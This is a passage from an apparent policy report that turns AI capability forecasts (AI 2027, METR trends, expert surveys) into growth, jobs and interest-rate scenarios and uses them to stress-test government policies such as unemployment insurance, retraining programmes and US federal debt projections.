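A modelled scenario combines trends like these with a story. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe almost month by month how a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its own research. They tried to be concrete so that readers could judge years later who had been right. 2027 was their single most likely year and their medians were later, though many people took the title as the date they expected. A forecaster can give AGI a 15% chance of arriving in 2027, more than in any other year, and still think it will probably come after 2030.

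The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, now revises its dates every few months. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median estimate for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

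In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published a simple version of its newer method, with three inputs. Kokotajlo estimates that AI already doubles engineers' speed, that the gain over their unaided speed doubles every five months, and that a 20-fold speed-up would amount to an Automated Coder. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19 times their unaided speed, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. However, the current speed-up is hard to know. Anthropic's staff reported a 4-fold speed-up in April, which would bring the date forward to about September 2027. A METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR considers too low, and even the upper figure would push the date back to May 2029.

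The group also extrapolated AI companies' revenue and METR's task lengths, and all three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. This increase in confidence seems generous, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and concede that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

The next revision came less than three months later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI itself accounts for a 1.7-fold speed-up. In August, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. All the forecasters now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, meaning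 that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Planners should take this date seriously but not just copy it into a budget. METR thought anything from a 1.3-fold to a 3-fold acceleration was possible. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate, which weakens the forecasters' claim that published numbers are open to inspection. Lifland and colleagues also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so a fund that wants to forecast what will actually happen must allow for a deliberate slowdown. These forecasts also date AI capabilities, not their effects on employment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that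 a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, but even from that a ministry couldn't work out when employers will change whom they hire.

The newest figures from each source look inconsistent mainly because they refer to different events:

| Source | What counts as the event | Newest figure | How it has moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, researcher survey | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 (asked in 2023) | 2060 a year earlier |
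| Forecasting Research Institute, expert panel | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 (spring 2026) | Rating of AI's impact by 2040 up from 7.86 to 8.06 out of 10 in nine months |
| Metaculus | A system passes tests that include robotics | April 2033 (February 2026) | Mid-2057 in 2022, October 2031 in 2023 |
| METR trend, illustrative threshold | AI completes month-long software tasks half the time | June 2027 to early 2028 | Task length up from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026 |
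| Computing-power models | Varies with the model | 2030s (early 2026) | Earlier |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers alone beat the best human team | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown (November 2026) | Kokotajlo gave 50% before 2029 in August |

### Forecasts that have come due

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who sits on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, compares recent AI forecasts, including his own, with the results. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but AI reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. In spring 2026, the median expert on the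 panel predicted that AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3.1 hours.

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the prize problems, which its AI had found and a computer had checked. The panel run by Murphy and colleagues did better, giving a 60% chance that AI would at least help solve one by 2040.

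*AI 2027* has held up fairly well by comparison. Its authors estimate that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Revenue has grown faster than they expected, but the Chinese government hasn't merged the country's AI projects, as it does by mid-2026 in the scenario.

These results are weaker evidence than the number of misses suggests. Unexpectedly fast progress caused most of the misses, so they are closer to one large error than to a dozen independent ones. Some tallies also count only the advances that happened. For example, Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* reports that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave the AI advances that later occurred an average probability of 9.7%, while specialists gave them 24.6%. A fair score would also include the advances that both groups expected but that did not happen.

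Forecasts of AI's effect on the wider economy have been much more accurate than forecasts of its capabilities. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. A planner therefore has good reason to move capability dates earlier than the surveys suggest, but much less reason to move economic dates by the same amount.

### From a date to the probability of a path

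A planner can connect a capability date with an economic one by multiplying probabilities. For example, a hypothetical fund might give a 30% chance to AI being able to do most office work by 2030 and, if that happens, a 40% chance to wide adoption within five years. The chance of both is 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12, or 12%.

The 40% must be the chance of adoption given that the capability has arrived. If the fund's adoption expert was also counting futures in which the technology doesn't exist, the product of the probabilities is meaningless. The path also has no single date, because adoption could come in 2029 if the capability arrives early, or as late as 2035.

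The other 88% consists of an 18% chance that AI can do the work by 2030 but employers don't adopt it widely within five years, and a 70% chance that the capability arrives after 2030 or never. The UK set has no scenario for the 18% case, which on these numbers is 1.5 times as likely as the 12% case with wide adoption.

### When to average the experts

Experts often disagree far more than a single percentage suggests. Sarma and colleagues cite one question on which a quarter of the experts answered 30% or less and another quarter answered 81% or more. Foreign policy specialists surveyed in 2026 for the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future* disagreed on almost everything about leading AI systems in 2035.

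Suppose one expert gives a 10% chance that the payroll graduates' pay advantage ends in 2031, and another gives 60%. The average is 35%, which neither expert believes, and taking the geometric mean of the odds instead gives 29%. Before combining the estimates, the ministry should check whether the disagreement would change its decision. At a cost of $200 million it wouldn't, because both estimates are well below the 83% at which the course stops paying for itself.

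If the course cost $600 million, the break-even chance would fall to about 28%. The course would then be worth its cost on the first expert's estimate but not on the second's. On the average of the two, running it would have an expected loss of about $54 million. If the ministry must decide everything today and trusts both experts equally, the average is the right number to use.

The ministry should keep the two experts' estimates separate if it can wait or start small. Perhaps the first expert thinks AI will keep making mistakes that employers can't tolerate, and the second thinks faster AI research will soon eliminate them. Two more years of evidence would probably favour one of these views, so the ministry's estimate is likely to move towards 10% or 60% rather than stay near 35%. It could train 1,000 people first and decide about the other 9,000 later, an option it would have no reason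 to consider if it looked only at the average.

Averaging too early can also distort calculations with more than one step. Suppose a fund gets into trouble only if AI takes over both accounting and legal work by 2035. One expert gives each event a 10% chance, another gives each a 60% chance, and both treat the events as independent. The first expert's chance of trouble is 1% and the second's is 36%, so the average is 18.5%. If the fund averaged first, it would multiply 35% by 35% and get about 12%, which is a third too low. The fund should carry each expert's figures through the whole calculation and average only the results, if it averages at all.

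## Turning AI progress into figures for growth, jobs and interest rates

Even if a fund knew the year in which AI could take over accounting and legal work, it wouldn't know what growth rate or interest rate to put in its plans. It would still have to estimate how widely employers adopt AI, how much more they produce with it, how workers and shareholders divide the gain, and how all this changes saving and investment. Each of these changes can take years, and some may never happen.

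### From capability to interest rates

Estimates of AI adoption depend on whether they measure users or hours of use. The share of euro-area employees who use AI at work rose from 26% in 2024 to 40% in 2025, according to *AI and the euro area economy* (2026), a speech by European Central Bank (ECB) board member Lane. Personal computers and the internet took about a decade to get that far. But someone who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as a user. The share of working hours in which people use generative AI is more useful for budgeting. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of about 3.35% for the United States in 2024, and the economists surveyed for the paper expect 10.1% by 2030.

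Price seldom keeps employers from adopting AI. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026), which reports on an International Monetary Fund (IMF) workshop, notes that the cost of using some leading models has fallen by more than 99%. Workshop participants said employers were held back by unclear regulation, compliance work, organisational inertia and managers who don't trust the output. The release of a better model doesn't remove any of these obstacles.

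Adoption doesn't guarantee higher productivity either. In experiments that Lane cites, ChatGPT cut the time for professional writing tasks by 40%, and customer support agents with an AI assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour. But a writer who finishes a report in three hours instead of five adds nothing to output if the report waits a week for a lawyer's approval. The gains are smaller across whole firms. Lane reports that AI adoption has raised productivity at EU firms by 4% without reducing employment.

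Measured productivity can even fall at first, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm takes 5 of its 100 clerks off their normal work for a year to reorganise the office around AI. That year it processes about 5% fewer invoices with the same payroll, and the benefit appears only later. National statistics are still weak evidence about AI's effect on productivity. US total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, grew by about 1% a year over the five years to 2025, but for most of that period AI couldn't handle long tasks.

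Investment in AI also makes growth figures harder to interpret. *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, estimates that US spending on data centres and factories for IT equipment has reached 0.8% of GDP. Such spending can raise growth whether or not AI makes the economy more productive, so the resulting growth is not proof of a productivity boom.

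Competition largely determines who receives the gain. If every payroll firm can cut its costs by 30% with AI, they will undercut one another until most of the saving reaches their customers. If only one company can supply the AI, it can keep much of the saving as profit. A pension fund that owns shares in the payroll firms gains little in either case.

AI's effect on wages and employment in a job depends on which part of the job it automates. Barhoumi and colleagues give the example of satellite navigation, which automated the hardest part of driving a taxi. More people could then do the job, which held wages down. Proofreading software automates an easy part of a writer's job, so the remaining work needs more expertise and pays better, but fewer people do it.

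Wages can also rise while the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, falls. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), a 10% expansion of AI raises the real wage by 0.35% and reduces the labour share by about 1%. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) puts past declines in the labour share at roughly 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year, but includes a scenario in which automation confined to the private sector lowers the EU's labour share by 8 to 10 points, which would take at least 40 years at the historical pace.

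Evidence of job losses is still thin. Aldasoro and colleagues found that between the third quarters of 2023 and 2025, US employment grew about 0.8 percentage points less in the sectors most exposed to AI than in the least exposed. However, they measured exposure by the share of data scientists on the payroll, so the result may partly reflect a weak period for technology firms. Karger and colleagues cite a US study that found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations. A Danish study found a similar fall, but the fall had little connection with whether the employer had adopted AI.

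The estimate for interest rates is the least certain. In *AI and monetary policy* (2026), Lane considers the natural rate of interest, the real rate at which desired saving matches desired investment. Firms that expect large returns from AI want to invest more, and households that expect higher incomes save less, which pushes the rate up, but workers who fear for their jobs save more, which pushes it down. If AI raises productivity and the gains then level off, the natural rate eventually returns to where it started. It stays higher only if AI permanently speeds up innovation.

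Barhoumi and colleagues warn that investors who expect an AI boom could push up real interest rates before any extra output exists, although they see little sign in current rates that markets expect very rapid growth soon. Such an early rise would be awkward for a government with large debts. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the US Federal Reserve, instead expects AI to reduce inflation and so allow lower policy rates, as Thiagarajan, Mocuta and Im recount in *From AI productivity to disinflation* (2026). He could be right for a few years, but if the natural rate rises meanwhile, lower policy rates would add to inflation.

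### The task-based formula

Economists usually estimate the productivity step by adding up tasks. If tasks that make up 10% of the economy's costs become 30% cheaper, producing everything costs about 3% less. In general:

**productivity gain ≈ share of output from affected tasks × average cost saving**

The affected share is the proportion of tasks that AI could do, known as exposed tasks, multiplied by the proportion of those for which employers actually use it. Here are two invented cases over ten years:

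| | Cautious case | Ambitious case |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% |
| Exposed tasks for which employers adopt it | 50% | 80% |
| Average cost saving | 30% | 50% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 3% | 24% |
| Gain per year | 0.3% | 2.2% |

The ambitious result is eight times as large, although no input more than triples. Because the inputs are multiplied together, economists with moderate, reasonable disagreements about each one can reach very different estimates of growth.

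The best-known use of this method is Daron Acemoglu's 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He estimated that about 20% of tasks are exposed to AI, that a little under a quarter of those would be profitable to automate within ten years, and that the average saving in total costs would be about 14%. Multiplying these three figures gives a gain of 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07% a year.

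The estimate is now mainly of historical interest because AI has become far more capable since the studies behind it. Its savings figure came from experiments with early chatbots, and its adoption share came from a study of computer vision. His method is less dated than his inputs, and anyone who thinks the estimate is too low can say which of the three numbers to change.

Most later estimates are higher. Lane cites a median of 0.68 percentage points a year of extra TFP growth from Aghion and Bunel, and 0.29 points a year of extra productivity growth for the euro area from Bergaud. The OECD expects AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 points to annual growth in output per hour in highly exposed countries that adopt it widely. Aldasoro and colleagues collected estimates with a median of about 0.5 points a year of TFP growth. But Karger and colleagues report that the Penn Wharton Budget Model projects a total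 GDP gain of only 1.5% by 2035.

Estimates of AI's effect on growth are easy to misuse because they measure different things, such as total factor productivity (TFP) and GDP. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, show how to convert one into the other. They add 0.5 percentage points a year to TFP growth in US non-farm business, which makes up about 75% of the economy, so GDP growth rises directly by 0.38 points. Higher productivity also makes it worthwhile for firms to buy new equipment. With that extra investment, GDP is about 5% higher after ten years than it would otherwise be, 10% higher after twenty and 16% higher after thirty.

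The formula also becomes less accurate as the gains grow. If the cost of producing everything falls by 3%, the same resources can produce about 3.1% more. If it falls by 24%, they can produce about 32% more (1/0.76 ≈ 1.32). The formula leaves out AI's effects on inventing new products and speeding up research, which people who expect very fast growth care about most.

### Bottlenecks and explosive growth

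Published scenarios differ far more than the two invented cases do. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several of them by their effect on growth. The lowest adds 0.12 percentage points to annual growth for a decade. In another, annual growth rises from about 2% to 18%, and in the most extreme it reaches 30% or more. At 18%, the economy doubles in size about every four years.

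*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, gives the main argument for slower growth. When people need several things together, getting much better at one of them soon stops helping. Tasks that improve become cheap and take up a shrinking share of spending, so growth comes to depend on the tasks that are essential and hard to improve.

The ambitious case shows how strong this limit can be. In that case, AI handles 48% of tasks (60% times 80%). Suppose it did them for free, but the economy still needed every task in the same proportions. The other 52% would cost as much as before, so output could rise to at most 1/0.52, or 1.92 times its original level. Over ten years, that is growth of at most 6.8% a year.

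The limit is twice the original output when AI does half of all tasks, 10 times at 90%, and 100 times at 99%. It disappears if AI can do every task. Participants in the IMF workshop likewise thought that the share of tasks automated matters more for growth than how well AI does each one.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model how wages change as automation spreads from simpler tasks to more complex ones. If there are always harder tasks that only people can do, and automation advances slowly enough, wages can keep rising indefinitely because investment in machines makes the remaining human work more valuable. If human abilities have an upper limit and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall before then if automation frees workers faster than investment creates work for them.

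Full automation changes growth because machines can produce output without workers. In an invented example, $1 of chips, robots and power stations produces $0.70 of output a year. The owners reinvest 40% of this, or $0.28, and $0.10 of equipment wears out. The stock of machines therefore grows by 18% a year, and so does output. In an economy that still needs workers, doubling the machines but not the workforce doesn't double output, so growth slows as machines accumulate unless technology improves.

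GATE, a model from the research organisation Epoch AI, adds investment decisions. Spending on computing power and better algorithms produces more capable AI, which automates more tasks, raises output and pays for more computing power. The model includes the costs of expanding quickly, because chip factories take time to build. Users can change the assumptions and see how the results change, which is more useful than quoting a single growth rate. If AI also automates research, there is a second feedback loop, in which better technology leads to more research.

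Slow and explosive results therefore come mainly from different assumptions about whether production will still depend on something essential that investment can't quickly supply more of. Human labour is the obvious candidate, but land, energy, minerals, legal permission and the time that experiments take could also be bottlenecks. If any such bottleneck remains, even brilliant AI gives a large but limited gain, but otherwise ordinary reinvestment is enough to produce growth rates that no large economy has ever had.

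Progress in AI research alone can't establish whether economic growth will become explosive. AI that outperforms every software engineer would still leave bottlenecks in nursing, construction and the electricity grid. But the slow economic effects of earlier technologies are weaker evidence against explosive growth than they seem, because none of those technologies could take over the remaining tasks one after another. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, whose work Karger and colleagues summarise, put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50% if AI can broadly replace human labour. A fund can reasonably leave 18% growth out of its central case, but has no good grounds for assigning it zero probability.

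### What central banks and the IMF assume

Official forecasts already include some effect from AI, usually without much publicity. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes budget projections for the US Congress, adds 0.1 percentage points a year to business TFP growth over the coming decade to account for AI. The Bank of Canada includes "limited gains" from AI in its projections, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of Canada Sees AI as Possible Boost to Country's Ailing Productivity* (2026). Planners who add an AI effect to an official forecast may count the same gain twice unless they first check what the forecast already includes.

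In January 2026 the IMF estimated that AI could add up to 0.3 percentage points to world growth that year and 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points a year over the medium term, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports in *IMF Sees AI Lifting Growth but Warns of Correction Risk*. The IMF also warned that if investors lower their expectations of AI, investment could fall and share prices could drop abruptly, spreading losses from AI companies to others and making households poorer, according to PYMNTS's *IMF Sees Threat to World Economy if AI Falls Short*.

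By October the IMF expected world growth of 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, and US growth of 2.3% in both years. Kurtenbach notes in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) that these figures assume the boom in demand for AI will moderate. The central forecast is therefore itself a fairly specific AI scenario.

For longer horizons, official scenario work has been mostly qualitative. About 50 people at the IMF workshop discussed two five-year scenarios. In both, AI can do a wide range of mental and physical work by the early 2030s. In "baseline diffusion", regulation, public resistance and shortages of skills and infrastructure slow its spread. In "runaway diffusion", it spreads everywhere quickly. The UK set has no equivalent of baseline diffusion. Barhoumi and colleagues give no growth rates for either scenario, so a finance ministry would have to supply its own.

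In the participants' account, licences, unions and political influence protect older workers under baseline diffusion, so most of the workers displaced are young, and some of them give up looking for work. Under runaway diffusion, job losses are wider, more households default on loans and banks come under pressure. Participants couldn't say what would happen to prices in either case, because automation increases supply while unemployed people spend less.

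Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, has described three paths for the US labour market: gradual AI adoption without mass unemployment, severe disruption, and stalled uptake (Axios, *Fed governor Barr*, 2026). On the disruptive path, which Barr calls a "jobless boom", output grows fast while many people become "essentially unemployable" (Lichtenberg, 2026). His speech is a good source of scenarios to test, but planners would need another source for the numbers.

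Dynan and colleagues give figures for four 30-year US scenarios. In three of them, annual growth in total factor productivity (TFP) rises by 0.5 percentage points. These three differ in who receives the extra income and whether people lose their jobs. In the one with job losses, unemployment rises by 1 percentage point and labour force participation, the share of adults who work or look for work, falls by 1 point. In the fourth scenario, annual TFP growth rises by 1 point, unemployment rises by 2 points and participation falls by 4 points, while all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population.

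The three economists follow the CBO in assuming that interest rates rise by roughly as much as TFP growth. They point out that foreign money attracted by an AI boom could hold rates down, while heavy spending on computing and energy could push them up. They also assume that the smaller workforce doesn't reduce GDP, because the remaining workers or extra machines make up for the lost labor. This makes it easier to separate one effect from another, but it is optimistic if displaced people also cut their spending.

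### What economists and AI experts expect

Karger and colleagues ran the most detailed survey on these questions, polling economists, AI professionals, superforecasters and members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents forecast the US economy as they expected it to develop, and again under three scenarios for AI capability in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that take a person five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, at no higher cost and just as reliably.

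Economists gave the slow scenario an average probability of 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. The figure for the slow scenario already looks too high, at least for office work. In that scenario, AI can handle half of all freelance software jobs that take a day, and AI had reached roughly that level on METR's tidier tasks as the survey was closing. However, the scenarios also include robots, which have progressed less.

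The median economist expects GDP growth of 2.5% a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s. Under rapid progress, the figures are 3.3% and 3.5%. AI experts expect 3.7% and then 5.3%, while superforecasters expect 3.7% and 4.0%. No group's median is close to 18%. But economists are uncertain, and under rapid progress their typical range for the late 2040s runs from 1% to 7%.

Their main reason is slow and uneven adoption, as with electricity and the car, followed by ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. This is essentially the bottleneck argument, which is respectable. But for growth to be only 3.5% twenty years after machines can do most things better than people at no greater cost, the bottlenecks would have to be very severe or employers very reluctant to use the machines. The AI experts' figure of 5.3% seems at least as easy to defend.

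The survey should be treated with some caution because only 121 of the 4,866 experts invited are in the final sample, and people willing to spend around eight hours on a questionnaire may not be typical. In the survey's favour, economic forecasts have so far been more accurate than forecasts of AI capabilities.

Karger and colleagues also found that experts' disagreement about the long run stems more from different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy than from different views of how capable AI will become. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the reverse. If the survey is right, a ministry that knew exactly when AGI would arrive would still have most of its uncertainty about growth, and would do better to study adoption than to commission another AI timeline.

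The unemployment rate would miss much of the effect on jobs, because many people who lose their jobs stop looking for work and are no longer counted as unemployed. Even after rapid progress, the median economist expects a rate of only 6% in 2050. Forecast labor force participation falls to 55.0%, compared with 59.2% after slow progress. The difference of 4.2 points is roughly 11 million of about 270 million American adults.

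### Three paths in figures

The table uses these results to give starting figures for the United States around 2050. The slow, continued and accelerating paths correspond to the survey's slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. Figures are economists' medians unless marked otherwise, with AI experts' medians in brackets for the accelerating path. The participation rate for the continued path comes from HRD's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*.

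Two of the growth figures assume that total hours worked stay flat, so that GDP grows at the rate the economists forecast for output per hour. Weighted by the economists' own probabilities, the three growth rates average 2.7%, slightly above the 2.5% they forecast directly, so the assumed figures may be a little high. The interest rates are also assumptions, which follow the CBO's rule by adding the 0.5 and 1 percentage point increases in TFP growth from Dynan and colleagues to an invented real rate of 1.5%. A planner should also test the accelerating path with no rise in rates, since Lane's reasons for a lower natural rate apply there too.

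None of the columns represents explosive growth. A fund that wants to include it should add a fourth path with its own assumptions, because raising growth in the accelerating column to 18% without changing the other rows would make the column's figures inconsistent with each other.

| Measure, around 2050 | Slow | Continued | Accelerating | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% (assumed) | 3.0% (assumed) | 3.5% (5.3%) | Karger and colleagues for the accelerating path |
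| Growth in output per hour | 2.0% | 3.0% | 4.0% (5.0%) | Karger and colleagues |
| Labour force participation | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% (54.0%) | Karger and colleagues; HRD |
| Unemployment | 5% | 6% | 6% (8%) | Karger and colleagues |
| Labour share of income | 52% | 50% | 45% (40%) | Karger and colleagues |
| Real interest rate | 1.5% (assumed) | 2.0% (assumed) | 2.5% (assumed) | Invented starting rate; increases based on Dynan and colleagues |

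## Testing government policies and budgets against the scenarios

Once a ministry has figures for growth, jobs and interest rates in each scenario, it can work out what its existing policies would cost and whether they would still work. It is usually better to check first whether they would still work, because when a policy fails, the faulty assumption is often one that nobody put in a spreadsheet.

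### Finding where a policy fails

Officials can run a first test of a policy in a workshop. They write down what the policy assumes, apply the policy to each scenario, find the point at which it stops working, and then amend it. They should test the policy unchanged, because participants tend to assume that somebody would have fixed it by the time the scenario takes place.

US unemployment insurance is a good example because Dynan and colleagues describe both its rules and its weak points. Someone who loses a job generally receives about half their former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. The design assumes that the person had an ordinary job, that similar jobs still exist, and that six months is long enough to find one.

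If AI progresses slowly, these assumptions hold about as well as they do today. They begin to fail in the third of the economists' four US scenarios. In it, AI replaces call-centre workers, then some types of lawyers, then workers in other occupations, while new jobs appear that need different skills. About 3 million more Americans are out of work or have left the labour force at any given time. An experienced call-centre worker might need a year to qualify for something else, but the benefits stop after six months. A worker who then accepts a job at two-thirds of the old pay gets no further help, and many freelancers get no help at all. In the fourth scenario, AI permanently displaces three times as many people, leaving many of them with no suitable job to look for.

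Officials could pay benefits for longer, but this would also delay those who could have found work, because people search harder as their benefits run out. Officials could limit the extra months to people in training. They could also add wage insurance, which pays part of the difference when someone takes a lower-paid job. Until its authorisation lapsed in 2022, a US programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade paid half of that difference for up to two years to those aged 50 and over. Dynan and colleagues cite evidence that the programme substantially raised employment and earnings in the short run.

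The officials would then have to decide who qualifies. Proving that AI caused a particular layoff would be very hard, so they would probably have to cover everyone, at a higher cost, or use a rough sign such as a mass layoff or a shrinking occupation. They should then test the amended policy against the scenarios again. Wage insurance is useful in the third scenario but does little in the fourth, where many people have no new wage to top up.

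Governments have held exercises of this kind on AI. In spring 2025 the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, ran a security exercise for about 30 participants with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. In the UK, the Government Office for Science wrote its "policy off" scenarios so that departments could test their own policies against them. It is hard to trace a change in any law, budget or programme to either effort.

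The workshops may still have succeeded, since an official who leaves one with a new worry may act on it years later. But Wack found that at most a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on his scenarios, so success shouldn't be assumed. A department could check with little effort whether a workshop changed its plan by recording the plan beforehand and comparing it with the plan a year later.

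### Robust decision making and regret

A workshop can expose the faults of one policy, but a ministry often has to choose between several. Robust decision making, which Lempert, Popper and Bankes helped develop at RAND, is a method for finding an option that does acceptably well in many futures, even if it isn't the best in the most likely one. Analysts use a computer to test a proposed policy against hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, then look for what the cases where it fails have in common.

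Suppose a retraining programme fails in 300 of 1,000 simulated runs, and in 270 of those failures, employers want the new skill for less than four years. The officials know what to fix, perhaps by making the courses shorter and more general, without having to agree on how likely the problem is. They redesign the programme and test it again. They consider probabilities only at the end, when they work out how likely the remaining failures would have to be to change the decision.

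An invented example with three scenarios illustrates the choice. A ministry can wait, start a full retraining programme now, or start a small one and expand it in stages. The figures are net benefits in billions of dollars, relative to a baseline of slow AI progress and no programme. Most are negative because AI displaces workers whatever the ministry does.

| Option | Slow | Continued | Accelerating | Largest regret |
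|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | −12 | −30 | 22 |
| Full programme | −6 | 2 | −8 | 6 |
| Staged programme | −2 | −1 | −12 | 4 |

To find the regrets, the ministry takes the best result in each column and subtracts each option's result. If AI accelerates, the best result is −8, from the full programme. Waiting gives −30, so its regret is 22, and staging gives −12, so its regret is 4. Staging's regret is 2 in the slow scenario and 3 in the continued one, so its largest regret is 4. The full programme's largest regret is 6, in the slow scenario, because it trains people who didn't need it. A ministry that wants to keep its largest regret as small as possible should therefore choose staging.

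A ministry that weights the scenarios may choose differently. With weights of 20% for slow, 40% for continued and 40% for accelerating progress, the full programme has the better expected result, at −3.6 against −5.6 for staging. With weights of 50%, 35% and 15%, staging is slightly better, at −3.15 against −3.5.

The officials don't need exact weights, though. Compared with staging, the full programme loses $4 billion in the slow scenario but gains $3 billion in the continued one and $4 billion in the accelerating one. The full programme therefore has the better expected result if the chance of slow progress is below about 43%, and staging has the better result if that chance is above 50%. Between those figures, the better choice depends on how the remaining probability is split between the other two scenarios. Waiting beats staging only if the chance of slow progress is at least 85%. The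 economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed gave the survey's slow scenario a 38.6% chance, which already looked too high for office work. If the ministry's scenarios resemble the survey's, it has a modest case for the full programme and almost none for waiting.

A well-known flaw of the regret rule is that removing an option nobody was going to choose can change how the others rank. Suppose the minister in the same example rules out waiting before the meeting. The best remaining result in the slow scenario is now −2, so the full programme's largest regret falls from 6 to 4 and it ties with staging. An extreme scenario can also decide the result, as with the payroll course. If staging gave −15 in the accelerating scenario rather than −12, its largest regret would be 7, and the full programme would win. Regret is useful for finding the scenarios in which an option does badly, but it is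 not a good enough reason on its own to choose an option.

The ministry can also use the table to improve the staged programme, whose main weakness is that it expands too late if AI accelerates. Suppose the ministry could pay colleges $0.5 billion to keep places in reserve, and this improved the accelerating result to −9 after the payment. The other two results would worsen to −2.5 and −1.5, but the largest regret would fall to 3.5. With weights of 20%, 40% and 40%, staging would then trail the full programme by $1.1 billion instead of $2 billion.

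Dynan and colleagues discuss a similar real choice. If policymakers wait, they can fit their response to what AI actually does. But data arrive slowly, and Congress takes time to agree. When Chinese imports displaced American factory workers in the 2000s, much of the policy debate came only after the damage had become entrenched. Waiting could be even worse if AI's gains go mainly to owners of capital, who would then have more money and influence to resist policy changes.

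They propose instead starting with small versions of policies that would be useful in several scenarios, such as a modernised version of the lapsed trade programme, and expanding them if the harder scenarios occur, perhaps through triggers written into law. A universal basic income fails this test at present because it would be an enormous waste if AI displaced few people. Paying every American $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as the federal government spends on everything except defence and interest.

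### Four AI scenarios for the US budget

Economists can test a whole budget in the same way, with current law as the policy. Dynan and colleagues started from a CBO projection in which US federal debt rises from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056. They worked out how each of their scenarios would change the 2056 figure if Congress passed no new laws. The last row of the table is a variant of the fourth scenario.

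| Scenario | Extra annual TFP growth | Who receives the extra income | Debt after 30 years, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBO projection | none | | 175 |
| 1. Shared gains | 0.5 points | Everyone, in proportion to income | 136 |
| 2. Unequal gains | 0.5 points | Richest fifth | 126 |
| 3. Job losses and new jobs | 0.5 points | Richest fifth | About 126 |
| 4. Permanent displacement | 1 point | Capital owners in the richest fifth | 126 |
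| Variant of 4 | 1 point | Richest fifth, as wages and profits | 81 |

In all four scenarios, AI leaves debt lower than projected but still well above its current level. Debt falls only in the variant.

Debt is lower when the gains are unequal than when everyone shares them, because the richest fifth of households pay an average federal tax rate of 25.9%, compared with 20.6% for all households. More people stay poor enough to qualify for public health insurance, but covering them costs less than the additional tax brings in. A finance ministry that looked only at debt would prefer the scenario with unequal gains, which is a good reason to look at household incomes as well.

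The economists didn't estimate the third scenario separately. They assumed that job losses don't reduce GDP and left out the benefits that displaced workers would claim, so debt is about the same as in the second scenario. Those benefits may be fairly small by federal standards. If each of the 3 million displaced workers received $20,000 a year, the total would be $60 billion, or a little over 1% of federal spending apart from defence and interest. The assumption about GDP is riskier, because if the lost labour isn't replaced, the government collects tax on a smaller economy every year.

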